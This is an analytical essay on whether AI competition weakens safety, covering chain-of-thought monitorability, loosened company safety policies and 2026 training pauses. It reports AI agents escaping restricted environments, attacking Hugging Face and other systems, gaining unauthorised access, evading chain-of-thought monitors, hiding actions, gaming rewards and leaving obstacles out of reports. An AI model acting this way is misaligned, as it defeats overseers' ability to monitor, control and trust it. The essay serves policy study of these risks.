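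Irving's objection applies to ordinary transformers too, since existing models already have a depth of more than a hundred steps, so "within a factor of two" is reassuring only if a factor of two makes little difference. The forum post cites research suggesting that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long without writing anything down. At that rate, doubling the layers would let it handle tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on that research, is not very confident in the figure and expects loops to add less than new layers would. OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's ratio into an actual depth.

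Some critics worry less about Astra than about the companies that might copy it. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability with careful technical specifications. But other developers were looping layers before Astra. ByteDance researchers worked on Ouro and *SMELT*, and Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that loops its layers twice, came out in July 2026. OpenAI's example might still persuade companies that looping works in the largest models.

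The experiments suggest that a standard would be easier to agree on now than later. If companies gain little from going beyond a few loops, they would lose little by accepting a common limit on depth, and outside evaluators could check it as Redwood Research proposes. Once a company benefits from 30 loops, it would have to give up that advantage to accept the same limit.

### When logs get worse by themselves

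Looping may have little to do with the fall in monitorability that OpenAI reports for Astra. Pachocki says monitorability is declining for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture, and Tech Brew quotes him as saying that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

If he is right, logs can lose value even if nobody chooses speed over safety. The race argument is that a developer will give up a useful log to stay ahead. But a developer could also keep its architecture, pay for its monitors and still find that the log reveals less with each new model. Suppose a monitor catches 90 out of 100 cases of misbehaviour in one model and 60 out of 100 in the next, for the same total cost. The cost per case caught rises by 50%. If this continued, even a developer with no rivals might eventually stop paying for the monitor.

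A limit on depth would not prevent this kind of decline. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability while they train a model and consider going back to an earlier version if it falls. These measurements would detect a decline from any cause, but the earlier version might be less capable, which would again be a monitorability tax.

OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal of its research. It also wants ways to check a model's alignment that don't rely on the chain of thought. One of its job advertisements, quoted in the forum post, includes the phrase "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability".

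Outsiders cannot confirm that architecture played no part in Astra's case. Pachocki knows far more about the model than his critics do, but he has an interest in defending its design. Researchers could test the general claim on pairs of looped and unlooped models that cost the same to train, like those in *SMELT*. They would give both models in each pair the same training in reasoning, then compare how well a monitor can follow their reasoning. If the looped models were as easy to monitor as the unlooped ones at two loops but not at eight, developers would also learn where to set a limit.

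## What AI companies have done when safety work cost them time

In 2025 and 2026 the leading developers loosened some safety promises with their rivals in mind, but they also stopped valuable work several times to fix safety problems. If the race argument is right, companies should avoid slowing down for safety, and those that do should fall behind. Later rankings, releases and revenue give some idea of how much stopping set them back.

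### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Under OpenAI's policy for models that could cause severe harm, a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that OpenAI might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

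OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to confirm rigorously that the rival has done this before lowering its own safeguards. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change and ensure that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but might not stop it. If OpenAI normally required a safety level of 0.8 on the Armstrong model's scale and a rival released a system with a level of 0.2, the last condition would let OpenAI lower its requirement to anything above 0.2. OpenAI's minimum therefore depends partly on its least careful serious competitor.

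The condition about overall risk may protect explanation logging more than it protects other safeguards. If a rival's model will already help anyone write a computer virus, a second such model adds little danger, because criminals can use the first. But an unmonitored AI agent can go wrong whether or not a rival's agent does. If each of two unmonitored systems has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape is about 2%. OpenAI would struggle to argue that switching off its monitors added no meaningful risk just because a competitor had no monitors. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception so far, and it would have to say so if it did.

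In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change came with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

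This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety promise, because Anthropic made the promise depend on its position in the race. It is also close to the Armstrong model's prediction that a leader takes only the precautions its lead allows. The new policy still allows Anthropic to pause without a lead, but rivals can no longer count on it to do so, which matters if the companies face a trust dilemma.

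The evidence that competition shortened safety testing is weaker. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI's new framework came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to rivals, saying it needed automated tests that could keep up because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The shorter reviews might therefore reflect better tools or less care. Finding out which would require repeating the older, longer tests to see whether they catch problems that the newer ones miss.

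Haste can also damage a safeguard without any change of policy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, by spring 2026, the company was producing tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. Staff had to judge each task that the automated review flagged, and they couldn't keep up. Anthropic also tries hard to avoid training models on their chains of thought, which can make their reasoning less readable, but it found that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. It blames several configuration errors in code that had grown messy over time, and doesn't say whether competition was the reason for the hurry.

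### What the companies stopped

Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to these training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewarding cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

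The company had made a smaller sacrifice in February, when it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

The larger interruptions came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided task by task what could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest run for longer, until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for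 customers continued.

OpenAI also had a reason besides the attack. Early tests suggested that Astra, which took no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development at that level, so the written policy may have influenced its decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable.

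OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and it found that in three of them Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly halted its own hacking tests, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By August 31 the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still on hold.

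OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI said they found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

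Late that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

In its latest delay, Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next advanced models by six weeks. Unlike with earlier delays, no incident caused this one, by the company's account.

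The table lists the measures from July onwards. The rankings are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Hugging Face attack and early results on Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Astra takes first place on Epoch's index in September. OpenAI's reported revenue rises. Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. |
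| OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 | The run is for later versions of Astra, so Astra's ranking doesn't reflect it. |
| Anthropic halts hacking tests and riskier training | Unauthorised access by Claude models during tests | Several weeks, longer for some training | OpenAI releases Astra on September 3. Claude Opus 5.5 takes first place on the Artificial Analysis index later that month. |
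| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reaches the internet | 11 days | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day. Google announces Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeds its authorised scope in tests | October release cancelled | OpenAI later releases GPT-6.2 Astra. |
| Anthropic delays initial training of new models | None, by its account | Six weeks | Too recent to judge. |

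### What two weeks are worth

Anthropic estimates in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept going for those two weeks would gain about 8% in task length (2^(14/122) ≈ 1.08). If it could manage ten-hour tasks before, it could now manage tasks of about ten hours and 50 minutes.

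By the same method, the 11-day pause comes to about 6% and Anthropic's six-week delay to about 27%. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in all, which comes to about 15%. If OpenAI had made no progress during either pause, the two together would have used up most of a one-month lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI continued some research during the August pause and could plan experiments or improve its tools during both.

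Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They were arguing for shared standards that would keep careful companies from losing out, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm, and they gave no figure for it.

### Why Astra's success doesn't make the pause free

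OpenAI released Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted its largest run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the most intelligent model in the world. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on Astra lists a score of 167 on Epoch's index, the highest at the time, even though OpenAI had paused for two weeks and held back an important run for longer.

But nobody knows when Astra would have come out, or how good it would have been, without the interruptions. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. If Astra could have come out in mid-August, OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales and of any lead the model gave it. A delayed model can still be the best available if it is enough better than its rivals. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run ever, using more than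 100,000 specialised chips.

The index is also too coarse to measure the effect of a two-week pause. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or about half a point every two weeks. Revisions to the index can change a score by almost as much. Epoch gave o1, an earlier OpenAI model, 142.3 points in one edition of its tables and 142.7 in another.

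Any harm the longer hold did to OpenAI's competitive position would appear in the models after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI never released the first of these, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned, but it gave the model's behaviour as the reason, not a lack of capability. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra was level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points on September 7, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, so that pause can't have given it the lead. The August pause might have, as the race argument would predict, by delaying a better OpenAI model, but Anthropic had also paused some of its training that month.

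Nolan (2026) calls the two companies bitter rivals and notes that they announced their pauses within weeks of each other. When pauses overlap, each company loses less ground to the other, as it would under a rule that slowed both. But the companies had not agreed to pause together, and neither could count on the other to do so. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI made its September decision without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

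OpenAI's reported revenue shows no sign that the pauses hurt the company either, though this is weak evidence. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, in The Business Times, put its revenue in mid-August at more than $40 billion a year. By late September it was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in an Axios report, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Even if both figures are right, customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained, and a company could lose months of research before its sales suffered.

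OpenAI has published a record of how well its models have predicted text over time, measured by perplexity. A pause in reinforcement learning might appear in this record as a flat stretch, but the measure could also miss the pause's effect. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which account for much of what reinforcement learning adds. Outsiders also can't verify the figures, because OpenAI calculates them with its own internal code.

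A company could provide better evidence by recording, before any pause, when it expects to finish its main training runs and how well it expects the models to perform. After the pause, outside evaluators could compare these forecasts with the results. Training runs often finish late for other reasons, but data from several pauses would show whether the paused runs fell further behind schedule than the rest.

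### Restraint after the alarm

Nearly all these pauses followed an incident or an alarming test result, when the companies already had strong selfish reasons to stop. OpenAI had agents that could escape its research environment, and another attack could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and more damage to its own systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

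Explanation logging is a harder commitment than a pause because it uses a developer's resources every day, even when nothing goes wrong. A company might stop training for two weeks after an attack and still refuse to spend 20% more on monitored work to prevent another that may never come. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their monitoring during the pauses. OpenAI began to require it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its remaining internal use of advanced agents. Neither appears to have withdrawn the monitoring since training resumed, although only a few months have passed.

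Anthropic's work in the spring is better evidence of preventive restraint, because the company froze its training tasks and reassigned its engineers months before it discovered the break-ins. It may have expected the freeze to be worth the lost time, since faulty tasks also produce worse models, so the freeze counts as quality control as well as care for the public. Anthropic later showed how bad such models could be by deliberately training one on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems to get a better score.

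Anthropic's sacrifice for safety was real, but it didn't prevent the break-ins because the company had not supervised its tests closely enough. It monitored some of the riskiest tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In its later assessment, Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, which have more reason to publicise a pause than to announce that they considered one and carried on. The September repairs are also hard to assess. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the two groups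 had not verified this when they reported their findings in October.

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 also suggest that it treats some warnings as more serious than others. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorised scope. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model. Yet in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes from OpenAI's own test results that the new model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

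OpenAI can reply that the two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, and that it gave GPT-6.2 its strongest safeguards yet. But GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released with High capability for AI self-improvement, so a loss of monitorability matters more than it would in an ordinary office assistant. Unlike an agent that breaks its limits, a log that reveals slightly less than the last one causes no visible incident. If companies stop only when something has visibly gone wrong, they could let explanation logging decline over a series of releases without ever deciding to abandon it.

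### With a rival close behind

If the race argument is right, restraint should come mainly from companies with a comfortable lead. OpenAI may have thought it had one in August. It had tested Astra internally and knew how capable the model was, so it could expect to do well even after a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic also both had plenty of money. Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source quoted by Reuters.

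OpenAI's decisions in September are harder to explain this way. It began its second pause when its best released model was level with Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic took the lead two days later, but OpenAI kept training paused for another nine days. It then gave up a release that might have helped it catch up. This is the best available evidence that a company will accept a delay when a rival is close behind or even ahead. However, rankings are a rough guide to how companies see the race, because each company knows about its own unreleased models but can only guess at its rival's.

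All these delays were short. The longest of definite length was Anthropic's six-week postponement, and the two OpenAI training pauses of definite length lasted 14 and 11 days. Companies may slow down only as much as their lead allows, or they may stop for as long as the repairs take, and these delays fit both explanations equally well. A case in which the repairs took months and a rival was only weeks behind would help show which is right.

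Anthropic's six-week delay may come closest to a test of whether a company will give up time for safety during a race, because no incident forced it and it is long enough for a close competitor to take advantage. If a rival one month behind kept working at the same speed, Anthropic would end up about two weeks behind. The loss could be smaller if the rival also pauses. The delay also covers only initial training, so Anthropic can still improve its existing models.
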